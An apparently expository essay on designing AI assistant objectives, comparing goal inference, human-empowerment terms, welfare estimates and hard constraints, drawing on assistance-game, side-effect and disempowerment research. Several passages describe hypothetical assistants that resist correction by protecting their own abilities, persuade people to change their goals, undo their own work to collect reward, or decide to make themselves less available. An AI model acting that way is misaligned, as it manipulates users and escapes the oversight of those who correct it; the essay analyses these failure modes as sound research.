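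Myers and colleagues say that the argument still works when the possible reward functions are not spread evenly over all states, but that it then needs a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. Suppose an assistant can clear the way either to a kitchen or to three empty storerooms. An assistant that maximizes the number of reachable rooms chooses the storerooms. The correction would have to include information about goals, namely that people mostly want the kitchen.

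Counting a person's options is equivalent to holding a belief about their goals. If a person is equally likely to want any of 16 rooms, their chance of getting what they want is 4/16 when they can reach four rooms and 8/16 when they can reach eight. Their empowerment is 2 bits in the first case and 3 bits in the second, so both measures rank the two situations in the same order. In a simple world without chance, an assistant that maximizes empowerment behaves like one that considers every goal equally likely and never learns anything more about them.

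### How uncertainty protects options

Suppose a system has to choose between two actions. Action A leaves every goal, listed or not, attainable with a probability of 0.6. Action B makes goal 1 certain and all the others impossible. If the objective contains only the goal-inference term, A scores 0.6 whatever the person wants, while B scores the probability that they want goal 1. The system therefore chooses B only if it is more than 60% sure that the person wants goal 1.

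Now suppose that, among the listed goals, the system is 80% sure of goal 1, but it gives a 30% chance that the real goal is not on the list. B scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and A wins. At 80% confidence, A wins whenever the chance of an unlisted goal is above 25%. The system then keeps the person's options open, although its objective has no term for doing so. If Du's assistant had given some probability to goals not on its list, it would have had a reason not to push blocks onto squares that it couldn't rule out as the person's goal.

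Economists found the same connection in human choices. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu today and an item from it later. These people never mind having an extra item, and they sometimes prefer a combined menu to each of its parts. Given one further consistency condition, Kreps proved that they behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

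V(M) = Σ (the highest U(x, s) of any item x in M), summed over the possible future tastes s

where U(x, s) is the worth of item x to a person with taste s, scaled by how likely that taste is. A diner with an even chance of wanting fish or steak tomorrow values a menu of fish at 0.5, a menu of steak at 0.5 and a menu with both at 1. The diner prefers the larger menu without attaching any value to choice as such.

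*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the result to people who sometimes prefer commitment, such as a dieter who picks a restaurant because it serves no dessert. An empowerment term counts the missing desserts as a loss, but a goal-inference term can account for the choice by treating the diet as the goal. People can also completely overlook one of their own future tastes, and Ahn and Sarver worked out when a person's choice of menu and later choice from it together reveal this.

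How much weight should the remaining options get? Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derived an answer for one type of assistance game. The assistant doesn't know the true reward function, and at every step there is a probability p that the human reveals it. Until then, the best the assistant can do is to maximize a discounted sum of

(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

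E[R(s)] is the reward in the current state, averaged over the possible reward functions. E[V*(s)] is the average of the highest total reward the assistant could achieve from this state once it knew the true reward function. E[V*(s)] measures how well placed the assistant is to serve many different goals, so it acts as an empowerment term. Its weight relative to E[R(s)] is p / (1 − p), so nobody has to tune it. If the human reveals the goal after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9.

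The formula also gives sensible results in two extreme cases. If all states have the same average reward, only the options matter. If the human will never reveal the goal, keeping options open has no benefit, and only the average reward matters. But these options belong to the assistant, and Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant that protects its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it or move out of their reach. The human in the model only communicates and never acts on the world, so there is no human power to protect. An assistant for people who do act would have to consider what they could achieve with its help.

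### What a separate term adds

A separate empowerment term makes the person less likely to reach their goal if the system's beliefs are accurate, but it can protect them if the system is overconfident. Suppose the term is worth 0.1 more under action A than under action B. The system now chooses A until it is 70% sure of goal 1. If it is 65% sure and that figure is accurate, it gives the person a 60% chance of success, when B would have given them 65%. If the true figure is only 50%, the term raises the person's chance from 50% to 60%.

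For the simplest measure of empowerment, this equivalence is exact. Let empowerment be the plain average of C over all N listed goals. Then

Σ b(g) · C(g) + λ · (1/N) · Σ C(g) = Σ [b(g) + λ/N] · C(g)

The right-hand side is a goal-inference term whose beliefs are a mixture of the system's own probabilities and a uniform distribution over all the goals. The uniform distribution has a weight of λ / (1 + λ), so a designer who sets λ to 0.25 is in effect assuming a 20% chance that the inference is worthless. The equivalence is only approximate if the measure includes a logarithm or a preference for reliability.

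An empowerment term that uses the same list of goals also omits any goals missing from that list. With four listed goals, goal-based power (at ζ = 2) is log2(4 × 0.6²) = 0.53 bits under action A and log2 1 = 0 bits under action B, so A scores higher. With only two listed goals, it is −0.47 bits under A, so B scores higher even though it closes options. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it doesn't need a list of goals.

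The other reason for a separate empowerment term is that people may value control over their lives for its own sake, which would hold even if goal inference were perfect. Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. Both get the person there, so a goal-inference term based only on the destination scores them equally, while an empowerment term can score clearing the path higher. A designer could instead add "walk there myself" to the list of goals, but only after realizing that it mattered.

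### Weighting by confidence

If distrust of the inference is the reason for the empowerment term, a fixed weight is an odd choice, since some inferences deserve more trust than others. A natural refinement is to let the weight fall as the system becomes surer:

c · Σ b(g) · C(g) + (1 − c) · (human empowerment)

where c is the probability of the likeliest goal. In Du's grid, this would probably have helped the assistant that treated every square as a possible goal. Its probabilities start out thinly spread, so empowerment would have had most of the weight while the assistant was still unsure where the person was going.

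It would have helped much less with the assistant whose two listed goals didn't include the real one. Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the list, and their probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the person takes a step that has a 20% chance under goal 1 and 2% under goal 2. Starting from even odds, the system now gives goal 1 a probability of 91%, although neither goal explains the step well.

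A designer can guard against this by checking whether any goal on the list predicts what the person does. Lazarski and Fisac mention robots that lose confidence and stop acting when a person's action is very unlikely under every hypothesis. A simple check is to add a hypothesis, "none of these", under which the person is equally likely to make any of four moves. If "none of these" starts at 30% probability and the two goals at 35% each, the same step raises "none of these" to 49% and goal 1 to 46%. The system in the earlier example would then choose action A.

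But behaviour cannot reveal some errors in an inferred goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates a person's reward function from their planner, the process that turns the reward function into actions. It proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. A person who always takes the second door may want the room behind it and choose well, hate that room and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing in particular and follow a habit. These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them.

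Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens the description, so an explanation based on a person's real preferences is about as simple as one based on their exact opposite. Explanations without any recognizable preferences, such as pure habit, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to supply "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational behaviour. They argue that without these, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

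Practical systems do make such an assumption, usually that people are more likely to choose what is better for them. When that is wrong, more evidence can make the inferred goal less accurate. Suppose one door leads to a terrace where people smoke and another to a garden. Someone who is trying to quit smoking wants the garden but goes to the terrace on eight visits out of ten. The system assumes that people take the door they want 80% of the time, so each visit to the terrace multiplies its odds that the person wants to smoke by four, and each visit to the garden divides them by four. After ten visits, those odds have grown by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096.

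The "none of these" check would not detect a problem, because the system predicts exactly how often the person uses each door. Confidence-dependent weighting would then reduce the empowerment term to almost nothing, and the system might close off the garden to make the terrace easier to reach. With a fixed weight, the loss of the garden would at least have counted against that plan.

A system's confidence can also be accurate only because the system changed what the person wants. In the two-action example, a system that is 50% sure of goal 1 does best with action A, which scores 0.6. If it could first persuade the person to want goal 1, so that it was 95% sure, action B would score 0.95. The person would then really want goal 1, so a rule based on confidence would not catch the problem.

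Allowing for changing goals does not remove this incentive by itself. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change in every round and scores each round by the preference the person has at the time. With this scoring, an assistant that can influence preferences gains by making them easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann propose defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. To apply this definition, a system would need to know that reward function, which it cannot reliably infer.

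Goal-based power gives a system less reason to change what people want, because persuading someone to want goal 1 does not raise a total taken over all goals. But it cannot rule out persuasion, because a large enough gain in the goal-inference term would still outweigh the power term.

### Guessing the next line of code

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* completes code only as far as it is predictable, and it has no explicit goal-inference term. The researchers trained it on 4,138 competitive-programming questions, each with a solution by a language model that stood in for a human programmer. They cut each solution at a random point and had a second model, given the code so far but not the question, estimate how predictable the continuation was.

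Entropy is linked to empowerment because a piece of text cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy. A programmer who lets the assistant write highly predictable code therefore gives up little influence. Unpredictable text can also have little influence, since a variable name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program.

The researchers tested the method on 554 new problems, with language models again playing the programmer. The method came first in all six pairings. In one, 17.6% of the finished programs passed all their tests, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. In another, the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the gains in the paper's tables range from about 30 to 190%.

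In the study with 18 programmers, participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's. They also later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the trained assistant, about 9.6 per suggestion compared with 12.9. Most participants (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long, so part of its advantage may come from interrupting less. No participant tried an assistant that explicitly inferred their goal, so the study cannot show that leaving out goal inference helps.

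It is also doubtful that the method leaves it out. The prompt that the researchers gave to the assistant asks it to "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". Even without that instruction, predicting text involves weighing up what the writer might be doing:

P(next text | code so far) = Σ P(g | code so far) · P(next text | g, code so far), summed over possible goals g

A model can predict a line of code either because the line would be the same whatever the program is for, as with a standard import at the top of a file, or because the model has inferred the goal from the code so far. For example, after a function name such as "is_prime", it can predict the next few lines because it has inferred what the function should do. The training method does not distinguish between these two cases.

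Suppose two goals are possible and each fully determines the next line. With an 80% threshold, the method includes that line in the training text if the model assigns its goal a probability of 90%, but stops before the line if the probability is only 60%. The method thus infers the programmer's next step and applies a confidence cutoff, much like the 60% cutoff in the two-action example. At the 6% threshold that the researchers used for real programmers, the line would pass even if the model assigned its goal a low probability, as long as it was above 6%.

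The method avoids assuming what the whole program is for. Its mistakes also do little harm, because users can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas the trapped person in Du's grid could not refuse a block. Participants accepted about 8 of every 100 suggestions and only had to read or type past the rest.

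## Adding an estimate of wellbeing

An assistant that has correctly inferred a person's goal can still make their life worse by helping them pursue it. Suppose a violinist practises almost every evening for an orchestra audition. She has wanted the job for years, so there is little doubt about her goal. But she sleeps badly, dreads picking up the instrument and has stopped seeing her friends. She asks an assistant how to use her one free evening a week. A goal-inference term gives more practice a higher score because it raises her chance of getting the job, while a welfare term does so only if her life would go better with more practice.

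A hybrid objective with a welfare term is

E[W] + λ · (human empowerment)

W is the welfare estimate, and E[W] is its average over the futures that might follow from an action. Suppose the extra practice raises the violinist's chance of getting the job from 40% to 50%. If the system estimates that the job would improve her life by 20 points, the extra chance adds 2 points. If losing her only free evening takes away 5 points, practice lowers the welfare term by 3. The goal-inference term rises by 0.1, with nothing subtracted for the lost evening. The empowerment term might favour something else, such as driving lessons.

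### What W could measure

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds. According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasant experience and little unpleasant experience. According to desire theories, it goes well if the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Estimating wellbeing requires different data under each theory and can lead to different advice.

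| Theory | Data that could stand in for it | The violinist's free evening |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Reports of her mood at random moments | A film at home, if she would enjoy that most |
| Satisfied desires | Her choices, stated priorities and later regrets | More practice, unless she would give up the goal if she knew more |
| Objective goods | Records of her health, friendships and skills | Dinner with a friend she has neglected, even if she would enjoy the film more |

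Mood reports are the most direct of these data, but an assistant that maximized pleasant experience might deprive people of other things they value. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives in it, apparently because they want to do things, not only feel as if they were doing them. An empowerment term would give life in the tank a low score, since nothing a person does there affects the world outside. Hoarding options would score poorly on a hedonistic welfare term, because unused options bring little pleasure. Each term guards against the other's worst mistake, which is a good reason to combine them.

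A desire theory produces a term much closer to goal inference. The main difference is that it covers more of what a person wants. The violinist also wants to sleep, to keep her friends and perhaps to have children one day, and a desire theory counts all of these desires, even if they barely show in her behaviour. Many versions count only the desires that a person would have if they were well informed. If a month of sitting in on rehearsals would put her off orchestras for good, then on such a version practice does nothing for her wellbeing. But the system would then have to predict what she would want if she were better informed, and it has even less evidence about that than about what she wants now.

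Someone has to decide what goes on an objective list. The list will also overlap with empowerment, because health, knowledge and skills are useful for almost anything a person might want to do. An AI objective that adds the two counts a gain in health twice, once as a good in itself and once as a source of options. Health then gets more weight than the list gives it, and the designers may not realize this.

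### Pleasure now, options later

Cannell's division of labour, with a learned model for the short term and empowerment for the long term, would avoid most of this work. He doesn't write it as a formula in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* or in his replies to readers' comments, but a natural version is

Σ γ^t · r(s_t), summed over the steps before T, plus λ · γ^T · (human empowerment at time T)

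Here r is a learned estimate of how rewarding the person finds each moment, and T is the end of the short term. Chess programs similarly calculate a few moves ahead and then evaluate the resulting position by general features, such as how freely the pieces can move.

Cannell illustrates a conflict between the two parts with the choice to spend $100 on a nice meal. Suppose the meal is worth 2 points, λ is 10 points per bit, and a person's options double whenever their savings double. For someone with $10,000, ignoring discounting, buying the meal reduces empowerment by 0.0145 bits, or about 0.14 points, so the assistant books a table. For someone with $200, it reduces empowerment by a whole bit, or 10 points, so the assistant advises against it. A pure empowerment maximizer would advise against it in both cases. The split therefore gives a sensible answer to the problem of savings that may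 never be spent.

Cannell's argument for the long-term part relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals call for similar means. For example, an assistant could help a person for years before it needed to know whether they wanted to found a school, sail around the world or raise a large family. Formally, Cannell claims that the best plan for gaining power and the best plan for fulfilling a person's values converge as the discount factor approaches 1, which means that the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

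He also argues that because people's values change, errors in a model of them grow with time. A forecast for the distant future that reflected this uncertainty would spread its probability over so many possible values that serving the average would amount to maximizing empowerment. This is the equivalence between counting options and considering every goal equally likely, applied to the person's future self. The short-term model doesn't have this problem, because what people enjoy changes little from one week to the next.

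As early evidence, Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase another agent's choices without knowing what that agent was rewarded for. The agent could collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel in a small grid world. The assistant moved out of the way when it planned far enough ahead, but with a shorter planning horizon it blocked the tunnel, because an agent in a tunnel has few places to go. The experiment supports the idea that empowerment is a worse guide over short horizons, although a small grid world is much simpler than a human life.

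The formal claim concerns a limit that people do not reach. They discount the future and they die, so at some point they have to use their money and influence for something in particular, and the three people's plans diverge. Cannell accepts that mortality restricts how far ahead it makes sense for people to plan, but he expects advanced AI to remove that restriction, for instance by letting people continue as software. He also accepts that the convergence fails for someone who wants to die.

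### Fun as an end in itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, objected to Cannell's whole account in a comment on his essay. Cannell had written that the drives for status, curiosity and even fun all derive from empowerment. Byrnes distinguished two readings of this claim. He accepted that evolution may have given people a desire for fun because ancestors who had fun, for example by playing, became more capable and left more children. But he thought it plainly false that people want only empowerment and have learned that fun is a way to get it, since people and animals play long before they have any grounds for thinking that play will make them more powerful. People want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, so a system that pursued only their empowerment would have different goals for them than they have for themselves.

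Cannell argued that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to drift, so a system can leave them out of its long-term plans. Byrnes replied that these values determine what people would do with their power. People may accept that their values will change and still care a great deal about how they change.

In his replies, Cannell largely agreed with the evolutionary reading but argued that the difference matters less than it seems. He said that much fun builds abilities, as the popularity of video games suggests, so an empowering system would keep or even improve it, and the short-term model can cover the rest. He added that designers could have the system discount the future at the same rate as people do, although doing too much of this would weaken the convergence he relies on.

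He added that most activities that seem to use up empowerment convert it from one kind to another. A night out with friends turns money into social ties, and a trip in a submarine turns it into knowledge and a good story. Only a few activities, such as eating an expensive meal alone at home, just use it up. On this account, the violinist's dinner with her friend is an investment. But then the assistant has a reason to suggest dinner with whichever acquaintance could do the most for her career instead.

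Another commenter made a related point about optimization, using the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory that music appeals to people because it is surprisingly compressible, meaning that listeners discover patterns that let them describe it more briefly. The commenter wrote that beautiful music may well be compressible, but a system that searched for the most surprisingly compressible sound would not produce it. Similarly, friendship and status give people more power than loneliness and disgrace do, but a system seeking only power would not produce them.

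Long-lasting suffering is a harder case for Cannell's division than fun or fine meals. Suppose T is one month. A patient has an ache that has never stopped them from doing anything, and an operation would end it at the cost of four painful weeks. The short-term part of the objective includes those four weeks, but the long-term part includes no gain, because the patient can do the same things with or without the ache. The assistant therefore advises against the operation, and for the same reason it gives the same advice every month for the rest of the patient's life.

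Cannell could reply that pain makes it harder to concentrate and so reduces a person's options. That may often be true, but relief would then depend on a side effect of the pain. If the designers instead set T to several decades, the learned model has to predict wellbeing over that whole period, which the division was supposed to make unnecessary. Cannell's suggestion that people who are no longer biological could have any pleasure for free doesn't help an assistant that advises patients today. The division works for small, brief pleasures, but most of what Byrnes had in mind lasts longer.

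### What users approve of

Cannell also expects short-term reward to be much easier to model than long-term values. Chat assistants provide plenty of data for trying to model it, because users can give a response a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what users rate highly in conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Unlike all the measures of empowerment discussed so far, this definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. In one of their examples, a person who cares about a forest is short of time and has an assistant write their public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents their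 view, they have been disempowered, even though they could have written their own at any time. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars since getting GPS has lost a skill but has not been disempowered.

A conversation rarely reveals what a person's true values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds and graded each from none to severe:

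- Reality distortion, which is severe when, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusions.
- Value judgment distortion, which is severe when a user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant.
- Action distortion, which is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

One Claude model screened 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, and a more capable one graded those that seemed relevant. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use.

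Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. The grades are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's grade, but that is a lenient test when the scale has only four levels.

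The finding about approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three kinds. Users who had apparently come to believe something false also gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had actually made judgments or taken actions at odds with their values.

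So a welfare term based on ratings would tend to reward an assistant for telling people what to think and do, at least until they regretted it. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and the data do not show whether the same user would have preferred a more careful answer to the disempowering one. People who seek direction may also be easier to please. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which would not be a mistake on the users' part.

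Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer and that developers use to provide reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, drew 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering responses. The preference model had also been trained to score honest and harmless responses highly, which may be why it did not favor disempowering ones as the raters appeared to. It didn't discourage them either, and Sharma and colleagues suggest making empowerment an explicit part of the training signal. This would create a hybrid objective that combines empowerment with predicted approval.

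They make an exception for people in crisis, whose immediate safety should come before their empowerment. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, so this exception would apply far more often than severe disempowerment occurs.

People's judgments can also change when they see what they have been doing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts donated by 52 participants to study how people ask chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. Many participants had not realized how often they did this and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. These volunteers may not be typical, but the result is what a defender of informed desires would expect, and it suggests asking people about their chatbot use as a whole instead of one answer at a time.

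### Deliberate use and time spent

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) examines people's AI use as a whole. The company surveyed 2,192 paid participants in March and 624 of them again in September. It combined the surveys with data on each person's use of Claude and with interviews conducted by a version of Claude. It measured life satisfaction, confidence in one's capabilities, self-knowledge and the quality of relationships. Measuring life satisfaction lets each person decide what counts as a good life. The other three measures could come from an objective list of what makes a life good, except that participants rated themselves on them.

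The researchers found that people's wellbeing was more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. HuffPost Greece reports that in the March survey, 86% called their use a conscious choice and 76% said they controlled how often they used AI, although 38% said they sometimes opened it out of habit. People whose use was more deliberate and controlled scored higher on all four measures. None of the measures was related to the number of minutes, days or conversations, and even the heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower wellbeing.

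*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the strongest link was between deliberate use and self-knowledge, with a correlation of 0.36. This means that differences in one account for about 13% of the differences in the other. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because people who see themselves as sensible and in control are likely to answer both sets of questions favourably.

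The study was observational, so it cannot establish whether deliberate use improves people's lives, whether people whose lives are going well find it easier to be deliberate, or whether something else explains both. It had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, and only 28% of participants completed the second survey. Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language report on the study, lists further limits that the researchers acknowledge. Heavy users and paying subscribers were overrepresented, and the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. People who cut back on Claude were also more likely to drop out, so the findings about change over time may miss many of the people who were least happy with their use.

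Over the six months, only confidence in one's capabilities changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Changes in Claude use did not explain the fall. Young people may feel less capable anyway in September, when many start a course or a job.

HuffPost Greece reports that participants who said they had lost a skill since they began using AI rated their capabilities no lower than other participants rated theirs. The researchers suspect that many people now count what they can do with AI among their own capabilities. The designer of an empowerment term must also decide whether to count what a person can do with AI. A term that measures what the person can achieve with the assistant's help does not fall when they lose a skill, as long as the assistant can replace it. Measuring what they could achieve alone would give the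 assistant an incentive to teach them instead of doing the work for them.

An experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the others (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using it. They also met more people in person and spent more time with them. Some participants described asking other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to AI.

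This does not contradict Anthropic's finding about time, because comparing heavy with light users does not show how lonely either group would be without AI, and the two studies measured different things among users of different products. But the experiment is a real case in which empowerment and welfare conflict. Participants lost a useful option for two weeks, which any measure based on options would count as a loss, yet they were better off by one measure of wellbeing, like the dieter who does better at a restaurant without dessert. An assistant with a large enough welfare term might conclude that it should make itself less available.

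### Autonomy and wellbeing in the companies' own rules

AI companies already have to balance people's autonomy against their wellbeing, and they do it in prose. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave and why, and OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document for its models. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often use such documents to generate training data, so the wording can influence what a model does.

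In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's wellbeing, including in the long term, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own affairs. These aims conflict when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy in such cases and generally to favour autonomy. OpenAI, in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, forbids its models to pursue their own agenda by steering users. It also wants them to support people's ties to the wider world and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

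An assistant that followed either document would probably help the violinist plan her practice if she asked for that, and might also mention that she sounds exhausted. It would reach this answer without calculating anything. Neither document contains a mathematical empowerment objective, because neither company defines the set of outcomes a person could reach, a measure of the person's influence over them or a value for λ. Anthropic instructs Claude to favour autonomy in general but doesn't specify how strongly. A model trained on many examples of such judgments will in practice give up some wellbeing for some autonomy, but nobody has chosen the rate, and it could be quite different for questions about diet and divorce.

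## Using hard constraints instead of a second term

In any weighted sum, a large enough gain in one term can outweigh any loss in the other. A system may therefore close off all of a person's other options if it is almost certain of their goal, or if it expects them to be much happier without those options. To rule out such trades, designers can set a hard limit on one of the two quantities instead of including it in the sum.

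### Three kinds of limit

Designers can keep empowerment as the quantity to maximize and put a floor under welfare:

maximize human empowerment, subject to: E[W] ≥ W_min

Hard constraints still need a welfare estimate W, but it only has to identify actions that would push a person below the floor, not rank the lives above it. The drawback is that the system ignores harm that leaves a person above the floor. If the violinist's wellbeing can fall by 3 points before it reaches the floor, the system will recommend a second job that lowers it by 2.9 points, even if the extra savings add only a hundredth of a bit to her empowerment.

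Another design maximizes success at the inferred goal and limits the loss of power:

maximize Σ b(g) · C(g), subject to: human power ≥ baseline − d

A hard constraint requires a measure of the person's power, a baseline to compare it with and an allowance, d, for how much they can lose. The person who is trying to quit smoking has two doors to choose from, so closing off the garden would reduce their power by 1 bit. If the allowance is less than 1 bit, the system has to leave the garden open, however strong the evidence that the person wants the terrace. The designers also have to decide what period the allowance covers, because an allowance of half a bit per day would let the system take a person from 3 bits to none in six days.

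The simplest design forbids particular actions outright:

maximize X, using only actions outside the forbidden set F

X can be any objective, and the designers don't have to measure welfare or power. However, they must think of every action that belongs in F, and the system must recognize those actions when it considers them. For example, a system that is forbidden to lock a person's door can still block it with a wardrobe. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) looked for an alternative to explicit constraints because they did not want to assume that designers can list all the relevant ones.

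### When no action is permitted

Heitzig and Potham suggest limiting the loss of power for everyone at once. They calculate each person's goal-based power at each moment, combine the results across people, and then combine those totals over time and across possible futures to get L, long-term human power. A system could pursue some other objective on condition that L never decreases or never falls below its starting value. They warn that either condition may be infeasible, meaning that no available action satisfies it.

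For example, a person can sign up for any one of eight evening courses, so they have 3 bits of power. Four of the courses will fill up tonight whatever the system does, leaving the person with 2 bits. A rule against any fall in their power excludes every action, including doing nothing, so it can't guide the system's choice. Applying the rule to the person's long-term prospects does not help. If they have 3 bits today and 2 bits on every later day, those prospects will still be worse tomorrow than today.

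Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Almost any action has some small chance of reducing what somebody can do, so a limit that has to hold with certainty would exclude almost every action. Designers can instead limit the expected loss or the probability of a loss, but then they have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The obvious repair is to compare each action with what would happen if the system did nothing. In the example, the baseline then drops to 2 bits, and doing nothing always passes the test. Research on side effects, the unintended damage a system does while pursuing its task, has found that the choice of baseline matters a good deal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that a system judged against its starting state interferes with changes around it. A system judged against a world in which it never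 acted has a reason to undo its own work. It might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the system had done nothing. Similarly, an assistant that gave someone a car could take it away a year later, because the person would be no worse off than if the assistant had never acted.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so taking back the car would count as a loss. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes problems with this comparison. In one example, a robot has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the robot predicts the effects of opening the door by assuming it will do nothing afterwards, it counts the vase as broken even though it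 could close the door on its way out. Under a hard limit, it could never leave the house. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example when a system is driving a car on a highway.

A limit on lost power can also stop a system from helping people make commitments. The couple who want a child will have fewer options if the assistant helps them than if it does nothing, so a strict limit forbids the help. To permit it, the designers would have to allow losses that people choose for themselves, and the system would then have to judge what counts as a choice.

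### The price of a limit

Designers who limit how far an assistant may reduce a person's power also implicitly choose a weight on power. Suppose the assistant may reduce the person's power by at most half a bit, and its best plan uses the whole allowance. If another tenth of a bit would raise the person's chance of reaching their goal by 1 percentage point, then at the limit the chance of success rises at a rate of 10 percentage points per bit. Mathematicians call this rate the Lagrange multiplier. A system that maximized a weighted sum would choose the same plan if its weight on power equalled this rate, provided that the available plans vary smoothly and each further loss of power adds less to the chance of success than the last. Lindner and colleagues note that designers can therefore think of a weight as a way of communicating a limit.

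How much progress on the goal is given up for each bit of empowerment protected depends on the situation. In another situation, the same tenth of a bit might be worth 5 percentage points, or 50 points per bit. If the best plan reduces empowerment by only a fifth of a bit, the limit makes no difference. Designers who fix a limit know the largest loss of empowerment they have allowed, but not how much progress on the goal they will give up. Forbidding an action can also rule out useful behavior, since a system that may never lock a person's door cannot lock it to keep out an intruder.

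A large estimated gain from relaxing the limit may reflect the system's error rather than a limit that is too strict. A system that has misread the smoker's goal, for example, will greatly overestimate what the person gains if it closes off the garden. If the error is large enough, a system using a weighted sum will close the garden, while a limit keeps it open and reduces the damage. Hard constraints therefore make most sense where designers trust their measure of the protected quantity more than the system's estimate of everything else.

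### A penalty that protects the last choice

Some penalties are so steep that they work almost like limits. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at a given moment with the formula

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h), summed over all people h

I_h is the goal-based power of person h, and ξ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. With ξ = 3, a person with no power adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit of power adds 1/8, and a very powerful person adds almost nothing. P is higher when the sum is smaller.

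If eight people have 1 bit each, the equivalent of one choice between two options, the sum is 8 × 1/8 = 1. If the system takes away one person's choice, that person alone adds 1. The other seven still add something, however powerful they become, so the sum rises above 1 and P falls. In general, gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each cannot make up for such a loss. An earlier version of the measure, which Heitzig and Potham published in 2025, used ξ = 1, so this held for gains to only one other person.

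The protection ends once there are eight other people. With nine people in total, the sum starts at 9/8. If the system leaves one person without a choice and gives each of the others five options instead of two, the sum falls to about 1.06, which counts as an improvement. To protect one person from being outweighed by gains to 8 billion others, designers would need a ξ of about 33, and the objective would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people. Heitzig and Potham concede that even their own level of inequality aversion may look extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, an idea from social choice theory.

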